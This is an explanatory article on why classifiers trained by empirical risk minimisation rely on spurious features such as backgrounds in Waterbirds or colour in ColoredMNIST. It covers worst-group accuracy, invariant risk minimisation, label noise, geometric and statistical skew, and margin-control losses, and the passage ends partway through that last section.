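# Why standard training relies on spurious features, and how the strength of the correlation sets the speed of learning

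## Spurious features, standard training and the question in dispute

A spurious feature is a property of an input that predicts the correct label in the training data but predicts it differently, or not at all, elsewhere. In a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), a neural network learns to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows are in green pastures and most of the camels are in deserts, so the network can classify most photographs correctly from the ground alone, but it fails on cows standing on a beach. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, cite a real case in which networks for diagnosing pneumonia relied on hospital-specific metal tokens visible in the X-ray scans rather than on signs of the disease.

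Features that keep their relation to the label, such as the shape of the animal, are core features. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) defines them more precisely, under the name "invariant" features, as those used by the classifier with the lowest worst-case error across all the data distributions on which it ought to work. All other features are spurious.

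A feature is therefore spurious only relative to a choice of distributions. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) discuss a collection of chest X-rays in which most images of pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung) also show a chest drain, the treatment for it. As far as they know, the collection contains no healthy patients with a drain. A classifier that relies on the drain therefore makes no mistakes on patients who have one, but it can miss sick patients who have not yet been treated.

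### Waterbirds

The standard test case for image classifiers is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both. The bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious one. A rule that uses only the background is right on 95% of the training images and half of the test images.

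Label and background together divide the data into four groups. Izmailov and colleagues count 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water in the training set. These are the majority groups, where background and label agree. The minority groups contain 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land.

An environment is a data source with its own relation between the spurious feature and the label. The training and test sets of Waterbirds are two environments. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine two training environments, one where 80% of the cow pictures show green pasture and another, from a different country, where 90% do. The difference between these percentages is evidence that the background is not a stable guide to the label. Standard training discards this evidence because it pools all the examples without regard to their source.

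### What standard training minimises

Write the label as y = +1 for a waterbird and y = −1 for a landbird. The network turns an image x into a single number f(x), and the sign of that number is its prediction. The margin of an example is the label times the output:

m = y · f(x)

A positive margin means a correct classification, and a larger one means that the output lies further on the correct side of zero. The logistic loss converts the margin into a penalty:

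ℓ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m))

The penalty is about 2.13 at a margin of −2, 0.69 at zero and 0.13 at +2. It never reaches zero, so increasing the margin of even a correctly classified example lowers the loss slightly.

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the formal name for standard training, looks for the network parameters θ with the lowest average penalty over the n training examples:

L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(yᵢ · f(xᵢ))

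Groups do not appear in this formula. On Waterbirds, the two minority groups together account for 240 of the 4,795 terms in the sum, or 5%.

Gradient descent does the searching. It computes the direction in which the loss rises fastest, the gradient ∇L, and moves the parameters a small step η the other way, over and over:

θ ← θ − η · ∇L(θ)

In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples instead of all of them.

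One more piece of anatomy matters for everything that follows. A typical network consists of many layers that transform the image into a list of numbers, the representation φ(x), and a last layer that takes a weighted sum of them:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

Training adjusts φ and w together, so a network can fail to use the bird either because φ(x) contains no usable information about it or because w gives that information too little weight.

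### The agreement rate, and a warning about notation

The agreement rate p is the share of training examples on which the spurious feature points to the correct label. Waterbirds has p = 0.95. At p = 0.5 the background carries no information about the bird. At p = 1 the minority groups are empty, so naming the bird and naming the background fit the training labels equally well. If s is +1 for water and −1 for land, and y codes the bird label the same way, the average of s · y is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. This average is the correlation strength, which is 0.9 for Waterbirds. It equals the ordinary correlation coefficient when both labels and both backgrounds are equally common.

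Small changes in p matter most when p is close to 1. Raising p from 0.95 to 0.99 cuts the minority to a fifth of its size and increases the ratio of majority to minority examples from 19:1 to 99:1.

Papers use different notation for this quantity, and sometimes similar symbols have opposite meanings. Nagarajan and colleagues use p for the probability of agreement. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), which reuses the coloured-digit dataset ColoredMNIST of Arjovsky and colleagues, uses pₑ for the probability that the colour disagrees with the label. Its values are 0.2 and 0.1 for training and 0.9 for testing. The 0.9 means that the colour points to the wrong label nine times in ten, though a reader used to the first convention could mistake it for a strong helpful correlation.

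Two theoretical papers use different letters. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2023) uses β for the rate of disagreement. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) uses λ for the rate of agreement and calls it "confounder strength", although λ = 0.5 means no correlation.

| Source | Symbol | Quantity | Agreement rate p |
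|---|---|---|---|
| Nagarajan and colleagues | p | agreement | p |
| *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* | pₑ | disagreement | 1 − pₑ |
| Chen and colleagues | β | disagreement | 1 − β |
| Qiu and colleagues | λ | agreement | λ |

### Three benchmarks from natural data

Three other datasets appear often alongside Waterbirds. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities. The label is hair colour (blond or not) and the spurious feature is gender; only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. CivilComments contains online comments labelled as toxic or not. The spurious feature is any mention of a demographic identity, such as a religion, race or gender, which is more common in toxic comments. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious feature is the presence of negation words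 such as "never" in the second sentence, which are correlated with contradiction.

Nobody set the correlation in these three datasets by hand, and a single p describes them poorly. The group counts that Izmailov and colleagues list imply that gender and hair colour agree (blond women, non-blond men) in only 55% of CelebA's training images, even though 94% of the blond people are women. The agreement rate for CivilComments is 62%. MultiNLI has three labels, so p does not apply directly, but 76% of its training pairs with a negation word are contradictions. Waterbirds is much better suited to studying what happens as the correlation grows, though Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that some of its labels are wrong. They keep the standard uncorrected version for their experiments.

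### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy can be high even when a model fails completely on the minority groups. The figures below are an invented example for a bird classifier and 2,000 images with p = 0.95.

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 950 | 931 | 98% |
| Landbird on water | 50 | 36 | 72% |
| Waterbird on land | 50 | 22 | 44% |
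| Waterbird on water | 950 | 931 | 98% |
| All images | 2,000 | 1,920 | 96% |

The classifier is right 96% of the time overall, but only 44% of the time on waterbirds over land. This figure is its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the groups. A classifier that used only the background would score 95% on average and 0% on its worst group.

Measured results are similar. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, on Waterbirds by ERM until it fitted every training image, including those from minority groups. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. The average weights each group by its share of the training set, so it reflects performance on data like the training data. The corresponding figures were 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA, and 82.5% and 65.7% on MultiNLI with the language model BERT.

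Average accuracy is also a poor indicator of a drop in worst-group accuracy. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training on Waterbirds early, average test accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.8%, while worst-group accuracy fell from 60.0% to 6.7%.

Worst-group accuracy also depends on the details of training. Using the same kind of network, Izmailov and colleagues report 68.8% for ERM on Waterbirds, and Kirichenko and colleagues report 73.8% on a version of the data that they generated by an analogous procedure. A gap of a few points between two papers is therefore weak evidence for any conclusion.

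### Missing features or badly weighted ones

One explanation for the worst group's poor performance is that ERM fails to learn the core features. Arjovsky and colleagues write that minimising training error leads machines to recklessly absorb all the correlations in the data. Their remedy is to look for a representation φ on top of which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. Chen and colleagues say it is widely believed that networks fail on new distributions because ERM does not learn the desired features.

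The opposing view is that ERM learns the core features but weights them badly. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that networks that rely heavily on the background have often learned features of the bird as well, and that the problem is in the last layer. In *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) distinguish two possibilities, that the network has learned the wrong features or that it has learned good ones but failed to find the linear predictor on them that generalises best. To their knowledge, nobody had tested this question directly.

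The answer affects how much of the network needs retraining. If the features are missing, the whole network has to be trained differently. If they are present, it may be enough to refit one linear layer on a modest amount of well-chosen data, which takes far less computation. The underlying question remains partly open. In 2025, Hill and colleagues still described the understanding of why shortcut learning occurs as incomplete.

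Worst-group accuracy cannot settle this question. In a simplified example, a network's representation contains at most two numbers: c, which is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and s, which is +1 for water and −1 for land. Network A represents only s and outputs 4s. Network B represents both and outputs c + 3s. Since 3s always outweighs c, both networks always predict the bird that matches the background. At p = 0.95, both score 95% on average and 0% on the minority groups, even though B represents the bird perfectly and A does not represent it at all. More generally, Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that testing a whole network measures its features and classifier together, not either one separately.

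Decoded accuracy separates the two cases. It is the accuracy of a new linear classifier that replaces the last layer and is trained on the frozen representation, using images where bird and background are unrelated. For network B, the new classifier can put all its weight on c and get every image right. Network A's representation contains only s, which matches the label half the time on balanced data, so no choice of weights does better than 50%.

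The procedure is the same for a real network. Izmailov and colleagues pass held-out images through the frozen layers, record the representations, and fit a logistic regression on a subset with equally many images from each group. On Waterbirds, the two smallest of the four groups in the validation set have 133 images each, so a balanced subset holds at most 532. They repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets, average the weights, and measure worst-group accuracy on the test set. The same procedure can also be used to repair the network by keeping the new classifier as its last layer, which is called last-layer retraining.

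Qiu and colleagues instead report a decoded correlation, which is the average product of the true feature value and the new classifier's prediction, both coded as ±1. On balanced data, a correlation of r corresponds to an accuracy of (1 + r)/2, so a correlation of 0.95 means that 97.5% of predictions are correct.

Blanking out the spurious feature to test whether a network can classify images without it can mislead, as Kirichenko and colleagues explain. In one of their datasets, the spurious feature is a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half of each image. A 1 typically has fewer white pixels than a 0, so the network may treat a black top half as a 1.

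Decoded accuracy also has limits. It detects only information that a linear classifier can extract, so the representation may contain information about the bird even when the value is low. A high value may partly reflect earlier training, because the networks in these experiments usually start from weights already trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs. Decoded accuracy also has to be compared with a ceiling, because some core features are hard to learn even without a shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues obtain this ceiling by training and testing a separate network on images with the spurious feature removed. A decoded accuracy of 85% is close to the best one could expect if that network reaches 86%, but suggests a partly learned feature if it reaches 99%.

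## When using the spurious feature lowers training error

The simplest explanation for reliance on a spurious feature is that it lowers training loss. If the core feature points to the wrong label on some training examples, the spurious feature can correct some of the mistakes a predictor would make using the core feature alone. This explanation depends only on which function has the lowest average loss, not on gradient descent or the network's architecture.

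### Adding log-odds

Let q be the share of training examples on which the core feature c points to the correct label, just as p is the share for the spurious feature s. Suppose that the two labels are equally common, that each feature is equally reliable for both, and that c and s are independent given the label. Independence here means that an image with a misleading core feature is no more likely than any other to have a misleading spurious feature. Bayes's rule then multiplies the evidence from the two features:

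P(y = +1 | c, s) / P(y = −1 | c, s) = [P(c | y = +1) / P(c | y = −1)] · [P(s | y = +1) / P(s | y = −1)]

The first factor is q/(1 − q) when c is +1 and (1 − q)/q when c is −1. The second factor has the same form, with p in place of q. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds of y = +1: c · log(q/(1 − q)) + s · log(p/(1 − p))

This sum is also the output that minimises the logistic loss. Suppose a fraction π of the examples with a given c and s have the label +1. Their average loss at output f is π · log(1 + e^(−f)) + (1 − π) · log(1 + e^f), which is lowest at f = log(π/(1 − π)).

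The weight on each feature therefore depends only on its own reliability. It is 0 at a reliability of 0.5, 1.10 at 0.75, 1.73 at 0.85, 2.94 at 0.95 and 4.60 at 0.99. Any spurious feature with p above 0.5 gets positive weight, but when the two features conflict, it decides the prediction only if p exceeds q, because the larger weight determines the sign of the output. Moving p from just below q to just above it barely changes the outputs, yet it reverses the prediction on every example where the features disagree. If the core feature is perfect (q = 1), its log-odds are infinite and the spurious feature adds no information about the label, so this explanation does not apply.

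### ColoredMNIST

The rule applies almost exactly to ColoredMNIST. The dataset uses MNIST images of handwritten digits, and the task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Arjovsky and colleagues flipped a random 25% of the labels, so even a classifier that identifies every digit correctly is right only 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green according to the resulting label, not the digit. The agreement rate between colour and label is 0.80 and 0.90 in the two training environments and 0.10 in the test environment.

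Pooling two training environments of equal size gives q = 0.75 and p = 0.85, so the weights are 1.10 for the digit and 1.73 for the colour. The margins of the optimal predictor are the sum and difference of these weights.

| Case | Training images | Test images | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and colour both right | 63.75% | 7.5% | +2.83 |
| Digit wrong, colour right | 21.25% | 2.5% | +0.64 |
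| Digit right, colour wrong | 11.25% | 67.5% | −0.64 |
| Digit and colour both wrong | 3.75% | 22.5% | −2.83 |

The predictor is right whenever the colour matches the label, which happens 85% of the time in training and 10% in the test environment. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reach the same conclusion for the squared loss, with digit and colour reduced to one bit each. On the reversed colours, the ERM solution has a loss of 0.985, compared with 0.5 for a predictor that always outputs zero.

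The optimal predictor still uses the digit. A predictor that uses only the colour has an average logistic training loss of 0.423, and adding the digit lowers it to 0.354 without changing any prediction. Like network B in the earlier example, the optimal predictor uses the core feature but follows the spurious one whenever the two conflict.

Trained networks come close to the predicted scores. Chen and colleagues trained a four-layer network for 150 epochs (passes through the training data) in the first round of their method, which is ordinary ERM at that stage. It scored 85.08% in training and 11.08% out of distribution. Two other ERM baselines in the same paper scored 12.40% and 17.14% out of distribution. In the original experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues, the network scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test environment. No rule based on digit and colour alone can beat 85% on average,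 so the training score of 87.4% suggests that their network had also memorised the labels of some individual images. A network would score 17.1% in the test environment if it followed the digit rather than the colour on about one in nine of the images where the two conflict.

The same kind of network can learn to classify by digit if the images have no colour. When Arjovsky and colleagues removed the colour, ERM reached 73.0% accuracy on the test images, close to the ceiling of 75%.

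### When the digit is the better cue

A modified ColoredMNIST makes the digit more predictive than the colour, reversing the original order. The digit predicts the label correctly 90% of the time, and the colour does so 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. With q = 0.90 and an average p of 0.775, the weights are 2.20 for the digit and 1.24 for the colour. The optimal predictor now follows the digit whenever the two conflict, and the colour affects only its confidence. Its accuracy should therefore be 90% in training and in any test environment with the same digit noise.

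ERM falls well short of this. Chen and colleagues report 88.63% in training but only 73.50% out of distribution after the first round. Their two other ERM baselines scored 73.06% and 73.75% out of distribution, and their oracle, which indicates what is attainable, scored 86.55%. Their appendix lists only the training environments for this version and otherwise follows the evaluation of earlier papers. Kamath and colleagues, who analyse the same pair of training environments, test on colours that are right 10% of the time. The prediction of 90% does not depend on that figure, because the colours do not affect a predictor that relies only on the digit.

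If the colour is right on 10% of test images, a score of 73.5% corresponds to a network that follows the colour on about a fifth of the images where the cues conflict. Following the colour this often would lower training accuracy by less than 3 points, because the cues conflict on only 28% of training images and the colour is sometimes right when they do. It would lower accuracy on the reversed colours by more than 16 points.

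Some of these errors may come from digits that are hard to read. If a network is less than about 84% sure which half of the digits an image belongs to, its reading of the digit is less reliable than a colour that is right 77.5% of the time, so the log-odds rule favours the colour. But few images can be that ambiguous. If misreadings alone kept the oracle below 90%, it misread only about 4% of the digits. Most of the gap between 73% and 87% therefore remains unexplained.

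### What pooling hides

In the original ColoredMNIST, as with the cows and camels, pooling the training environments discards the evidence that the spurious feature is unstable. If the log-odds rule is applied to each environment separately, the digit gets a weight of 1.10 in both, but the colour gets 1.39 in one and 2.20 in the other. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the makers of MNIST shuffled the data to give the training and test sets similar mixes of writers, which discarded the information about what is stable across writers.

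Their simplest example uses numbers instead of images. A cause X₁ has variance σ². The target Y is X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and an effect X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. The best linear prediction of Y from both is

Ŷ = X₁ · 1/(σ² + 1) + X₂ · σ²/(σ² + 1)

In an environment with σ² = 10, the weight on the effect is 0.91, and at σ² = 20 it is 0.95. Pooling equal amounts of data from both gives 0.94. The regression is accurate as long as X₂ keeps following Y, but its error can grow without limit if something else changes X₂. The regression on X₁ alone has a coefficient of 1 in every environment and is the only rule whose error stays finite across all of them. ERM does not select it because its training error is higher.

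Reweighting the environments does not solve the problem. Arjovsky and colleagues prove, under standard regularity conditions, that minimising the worst error over the training environments amounts to minimising some weighted average of their errors. In ColoredMNIST, every weighted average of the two environments has a p between 0.80 and 0.90. This is above 0.75, so colour predicts the label better than digit shape does under any weighting.

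This motivates their remedy, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which requires a representation for which one classifier is optimal in every training environment. In ColoredMNIST, a representation that includes the colour fails this requirement because the best weight on the colour differs between environments. Kamath and colleagues show that with unlimited data, exact IRM chooses the predictor that uses only the digit, which has a squared loss of 0.375 in every environment. By design, IRM accepts lower training accuracy, here 75% instead of 85%, to obtain a predictor that does not depend on the colour.

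### When more data would help

Even when the core feature is imperfect, a spurious feature is useful only if it carries information about the label that the core feature lacks. The colour in ColoredMNIST carries such information because Arjovsky and colleagues chose the colours after flipping the labels, so the colour is evidence of whether a label was flipped. Suppose instead that they had matched the colour to the digit's own class on 90% of images and then flipped 25% of the labels. The colour would still agree with the final label 70% of the time, but it would add no information about the label once the digit is known, so its optimal weight would be zero.

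*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang et al., 2020) uses this distinction to work out when IRM has an advantage. Under covariate shift, the inputs change between environments but the probability of each label given the whole input does not. The spurious feature then adds no information about the label beyond the core feature, and with enough data ERM and IRM learn the same predictor. The probability does change if the spurious feature is an effect of the label (an "anti-causal" feature), like the chest drain in the X-ray example, or if a hidden third factor (a confounder) influences both the feature and the label.

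Their theory also says how many examples each method needs. To come within ν of the lowest possible expected loss with probability 1 − δ, when choosing among |H| candidate predictors, it is enough for ERM to have more than

(8L²/ν²) · log(2|H|/δ)

examples, where L is an upper bound on the loss. Under covariate shift, the corresponding number for IRM is the larger of

(8L²/ν²) · log(4|H|/δ) and (16L′⁴/ε²) · log(2/δ)

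where L′ bounds the gradient of the loss and ε is the permitted violation of the invariance condition. With many candidates the first expression dominates. It exceeds the number for ERM only by (8L²/ν²) · log 2, so neither method has a clear advantage.

With anti-causal or confounded features, the formula for ERM stays the same, but the predictor it converges to uses the spurious feature. No amount of data from the same environments corrects this. For linear and polynomial models of the data, Ahuja and colleagues prove that IRM comes within about √ε of the predictor that uses only the core feature, given a number of examples proportional to 1/ε². The guarantee also requires the number of training environments to grow with the dimension of the input, which is hard to meet for images.

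They tested the theory on four versions of ColoredMNIST with between 1,000 and 60,000 training images. In the covariate-shift version, they left the labels uncorrupted and created the correlation by selection, keeping an image more often if its randomly chosen colour matched its label. ERM and IRM performed similarly on this version. In the other three, which had anti-causal colours, confounded colours or a mixture of the two, ERM did badly at every training set size.

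It is debatable how many real tasks resemble those three versions. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that when people label images by looking at them, the relation between image and label is often stable, which would give ERM a good chance of success. They contrast this with predicting a biopsy result from an X-ray, where the label comes from outside the image and the relation may change.

### Label noise and memorisation

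Wrong labels can also make a spurious feature useful in training when it adds no information about the labels beyond what the core features provide. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) studies this effect in an overparameterised linear classifier, one with more adjustable weights than training examples. Its inputs contain a few core features, a few spurious features and many irrelevant random ones. The core features determine the original label, and the spurious features agree with it at rate p (γ in the paper). Random noise then flips a share η of the labels. With unlimited data, using the spurious features would not improve the classifier's predictions.

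The classifier can fit all n training examples by using the random features to memorise the ones that the other features get wrong. A classifier based on the core features has to memorise the ηn examples with flipped labels. One based on the spurious features has to memorise the minority examples with intact labels and the majority examples with flipped labels, which total [(1 − p)(1 − η) + pη]n. This is n(1 − p)(1 − 2η) more examples than the classifier based on the core features has to memorise.

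The theorem compares this extra burden with the cost of using the features themselves, measured by the squared length of the weight vector. If C is the average cost of memorising an example, the classifier based on the spurious features is the smaller one overall, with high probability, when

‖w_core‖² − ‖w_spurious‖² ≥ n(1 − p)(1 − 2η)C

Gradient descent tends towards the smallest weights that fit the data, so it tends to learn the spurious solution when this condition holds. A stronger correlation and noisier labels make the condition easier to meet, and more data makes it harder. For instance, at n = 1,000 and p = 0.99, the spurious classifier must memorise 10 more examples than the core classifier if all labels are correct, but only 5 more if a quarter of them are wrong.

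In a simulation with these values of n and p, Qiao and Low found that ERM classified the minority groups almost perfectly when the labels were clean. As they added label noise, error rose much more on the minority groups than on the majority groups, and more data reduced both errors. This reliance on the spurious feature therefore differs from the reliance in Arjovsky and colleagues' ColoredMNIST, which persists however many images the training set contains.

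In Qiao and Low's own experiments on ColoredMNIST, ERM was competitive with methods designed for new distributions when there was almost no label noise, even though p averaged 0.85. Its accuracy fell quickly as the noise increased. Noise also hurt ERM on the photographs in Waterbirds, which Qiao and Low divided into two environments with different shares of minority images and equal weight in training. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy from 81.5% to 64.6%.

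However, methods that resist memorisation had no consistent advantage on such data. Qiao and Low suggest that pretraining and data augmentation already limit memorisation there, and that some spurious features are no easier to learn than the intended features. In CelebA, for example, gender may be harder to learn than hair colour. *A Language Anchor-Guided Method for Robust Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that the accuracy of methods for new distributions drops significantly as label noise increases, despite their theoretical robustness.

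Memorisation explains at most part of the result on the modified ColoredMNIST, where a tenth of the labels contradict the digit. A network that had memorised most of those labels would score well above 90% in training, but the one that scored 73.50% out of distribution reached only 88.63% in training. Chen and colleagues conclude that ERM can fail to learn the core feature well enough even when that feature predicts the label better than the spurious one.

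## Why gradient descent uses the spurious feature when the core feature would suffice

Reliance on a spurious feature is even harder to explain when the core feature predicts every label. Nagarajan and colleagues built such a case from MNIST by converting each digit image into 50,000 random features, enough for a linear classifier to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 without error. They then added a spurious feature, +100 or −100, whose sign agreed with the label in a fraction p of the training images. A classifier could ignore this feature and still fit every training image. But when they reversed its sign on the test images, accuracy fell progressively as the training p rose from 0.5 to 1.

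### Five constraints on an easy task

To find out why, Nagarajan and colleagues defined a class of easy tasks with five constraints, each of which rules out a simpler explanation for the failure.

1. The core features predict the label perfectly in every environment, so the log-odds argument does not apply.
2. The core features have the same distribution in every environment. Otherwise, partly hidden animals at test time could cause errors by themselves.
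3. Core and spurious features are independent given the label, so the classifier cannot exploit a relation between them that holds only in training.
4. The spurious feature is a single number that takes two values in training, +B and −B. With many weak spurious features, their sum could predict every label.
5. The input lists the core and spurious features separately, so the classifier does not have to disentangle them.

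The simplest such task has two inputs. The core feature equals the label y, and the spurious feature equals yB with probability p and −yB otherwise. A linear classifier with weights w_c and w_s has a margin of w_c + B·w_s on majority examples and w_c − B·w_s on minority examples.

Theory seems to predict that gradient descent will ignore the spurious feature in the two-input task. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that, if a linear classifier can fit all the training labels, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the direction of the maximum-margin classifier. This is the classifier with the smallest sum of squared weights among those with a margin of at least 1 on every training example. Here it has w_c = 1 and w_s = 0 for every p below 1. Any nonzero w_s would lower the margin of one group, and w_c would have to grow to bring it back to 1.

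### Geometric skew

Real examples differ in how clearly they show the core feature, and this changes the result. Suppose that the core feature has a strength of 1 on most examples but only 0.25 on a few hard ones, such as birds half hidden by reeds. The sign is always right, so the core feature still predicts every label. Let B = 1, and suppose that all the hard training examples happen to be in the majority group. The maximum-margin classifier then has to satisfy

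0.25·w_c + w_s ≥ 1 (hard majority examples)

w_c − w_s ≥ 1 (minority examples)

Using the core feature alone requires w_c = 4, which gives a sum of squared weights of 16. The solution with the smallest sum is w_c = 1.6 and w_s = 0.6, which gives 2.92. This solution fits every training example, but it misclassifies a hard test example with a misleading spurious feature, because the margin is 0.25 × 1.6 − 0.6 = −0.2.

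A single hard example in the minority would prevent this. It would add the constraint 0.25·w_c − w_s ≥ 1, and the best solution would then be w_c = 4 and w_s = 0. The correlation matters because it determines how likely the minority is to contain such an example. A training set of 1,000 has about 200 minority examples at p = 0.80, 50 at p = 0.95 and 10 at p = 0.99. If 2% of all examples are hard, the chance that none of the minority examples is hard is 2%, 36% and 82% respectively.

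Nagarajan and colleagues call this imbalance geometric skew. They measure it by comparing the length of two weight vectors that use only core features: w_min, the shortest that gives every minority example a margin of at least 1, and w_all, the shortest that does so for the whole training set. For B = 1, the informal version of their theorem states that

1 − 2·√(‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖) ≤ w_s ≤ ‖w_all‖/‖w_min‖ − 1

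In the example above the ratio is 1/4, so the bounds are 0 and 3, and the actual value is 0.6. The bounds are loose, as Nagarajan and colleagues acknowledge, but they give the right trend. As p approaches 1, the minority shrinks, the ratio falls towards 0 and w_s must be at least about 1. Reversing the spurious feature then lowers a margin of about 1 by about 2, making it negative. As p approaches 0.5, the ratio rises towards 1 and w_s must shrink towards 0.

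The theorem depends on the empirical premise that fitting more examples takes larger weights. Nagarajan and colleagues confirmed this for random features of MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). They suspect, but do not prove, that this happens because larger samples contain rarer and harder examples. For neural networks, they used the distance that the weights travel from their starting values as a proxy. This distance also grew with training set size, though it levelled off for a ResNet trained with a decaying step size.

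The effect also appears in non-image data. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a maximum-margin classifier to separate lower from higher levels of obesity using 20 features, including height, weight and means of transport. On the original data, it made no test errors and gave almost no weight to public transport. They then selected a training set in which public transport agreed with the label for 581 people and disagreed for 10, a p of 0.98. The classifier trained on this set was right for 99.5% of test cases where the feature agreed with the label, but only 57.2% of those where it disagreed.

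### Statistical skew

Gradient descent can also rely on the spurious feature when the maximum-margin classifier does not, because it takes so long to get there. The two-input task with B = 1 has an exact solution if the loss is exponential, e^(−m), which behaves much like the logistic loss at large margins. Starting from zero weights and taking very small steps, gradient descent reaches

w_c + w_s = log(1 + 2pt)

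w_c − w_s = log(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

where t is the step size times the number of steps. These are the margins on the majority and the minority. Solving for the weights gives the following values of w_s/w_c.

| Training time t | p = 0.75 | p = 0.95 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

At a step size of 0.001, the last row corresponds to a billion steps.

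The spurious weight w_s rises towards ½ · log(p/(1 − p)), half the log-odds weight from the previous section, and never shrinks. Its share falls only because the core weight keeps growing. At the start, all examples have the same loss, so the first steps increase w_s in proportion to (2p − 1)B, the correlation strength times the size of the feature. By the time the minority examples dominate the loss, the gradients are small, so the weights change slowly.

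Nagarajan and colleagues call this second effect statistical skew and prove a general version for the exponential loss. For any easy task and any training set without geometric skew, the ratio of the spurious to the core part of the output satisfies

Ω( log[(1 + p)/(1 + √(p(1 − p)))] / log t ) ≤ B·w_s/|w_c · x_c| ≤ O( log[p/(1 − p)] / log t )

where Ω and O mean "up to a constant factor". Both bounds are 0 at p = 0.5, and the upper one grows without limit as p approaches 1.

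In the two-input task, this reliance causes no errors if only the sign of the spurious feature changes, because w_s stays below w_c. For errors to appear, the feature must also be stronger at test time than in training, by a factor of about 2.7 at p = 0.95 and t = 100. The reliance can also cause errors on inputs where the core feature is weak.

To isolate statistical skew in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues copied images, since exact copies change the average loss but not the maximum-margin classifier. In their MNIST experiment, the spurious feature was a second image channel with all its pixels on or off. They made two versions of each of 30,000 images, one whose feature agreed with the label and one whose feature disagreed, for a balanced set of 60,000. They then added copies of the agreeing versions until these outnumbered the disagreeing ones by 10 to 1. A fully connected network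 trained on the larger set was less robust to changes in the spurious feature than one trained on the balanced set.

They found the same for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a coloured line as the spurious feature. They started from 5,000 distinct images, and about nine in ten images in the skewed set had the line that matched their class. But even the network trained on the balanced set was not fully robust, and they suspect other causes specific to how neural networks learn.

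Oversampling the minority removes statistical skew but not geometric skew, because repeated examples leave the maximum-margin classifier unchanged. For geometric skew, Nagarajan and colleagues suggest scaling down the minority's margins during training, so that fitting the minority takes larger weights. This requires knowing which examples are in the minority.

### Maximum margins and memorised noise

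Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) criticize Nagarajan and colleagues in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, pointing out that a positive weight on the spurious feature does not by itself imply poor accuracy. They give a linear task where accuracy on the minority falls below chance. Each input consists of a spurious feature multiplied by B, a core feature exactly equal to the label, and d − 2 numbers that are noise. They trained a linear classifier with d = 300 and B = 10 on 1,000 examples at p = 0.9 and tested it at p = 0.1. After 50,000 epochs it fitted all the training data, with a loss of about 10⁻⁹, but classified less than 40% of the test data correctly. Its test accuracy was about 90% when the spurious feature agreed with the label and about 30% when it did not.

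The classifier uses the spurious feature for the majority and memorises the minority examples by their noise. To memorise them, it can add up their noise vectors, each multiplied by its example's label, and use a multiple of the sum as weights. Each minority example then gains a margin proportional to d, because its own noise is part of the sum. For a majority example, the contributions mostly cancel, leaving a random error that grows only with √d. Because B is large, a small weight on the spurious feature is enough.

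Puli and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin classifier depends more on the spurious feature than on the core feature, with high probability, when the following conditions hold for n examples, k of them in the minority:

k < n/10, d ≥ C₁ · k · log(3n) and B > C₂ · √(d/k)

where C₁ and C₂ are constants and n is large enough. Accuracy on new minority examples is then at most 50%. The conditions can hold even when d is smaller than n, so the problem does not require more weights than examples. The experiment is weaker evidence than the theorem that maximum margins are the cause. Gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin classifier so slowly that statistical skew could still contribute after 50,000 epochs.

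*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) likewise describes classifiers that fit the majority using spurious features and then overfit the remaining minority examples.

### Margin control

Puli and colleagues propose making all margins equal instead of maximizing the smallest one. In their linear task with d < n, they prove that the only classifier with the same margin b on every training example has a weight of b on the core feature and 0 on everything else. A classifier that uses the spurious feature tends to have larger margins on the majority than on the minority.

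They call loss functions that encourage equal margins margin control. These losses fall until the margin reaches a target and then rise. One of them, spectral decoupling, adds a penalty on the squared output to the logistic loss:

log(1 + e^(−m)) + λ · f(x)²

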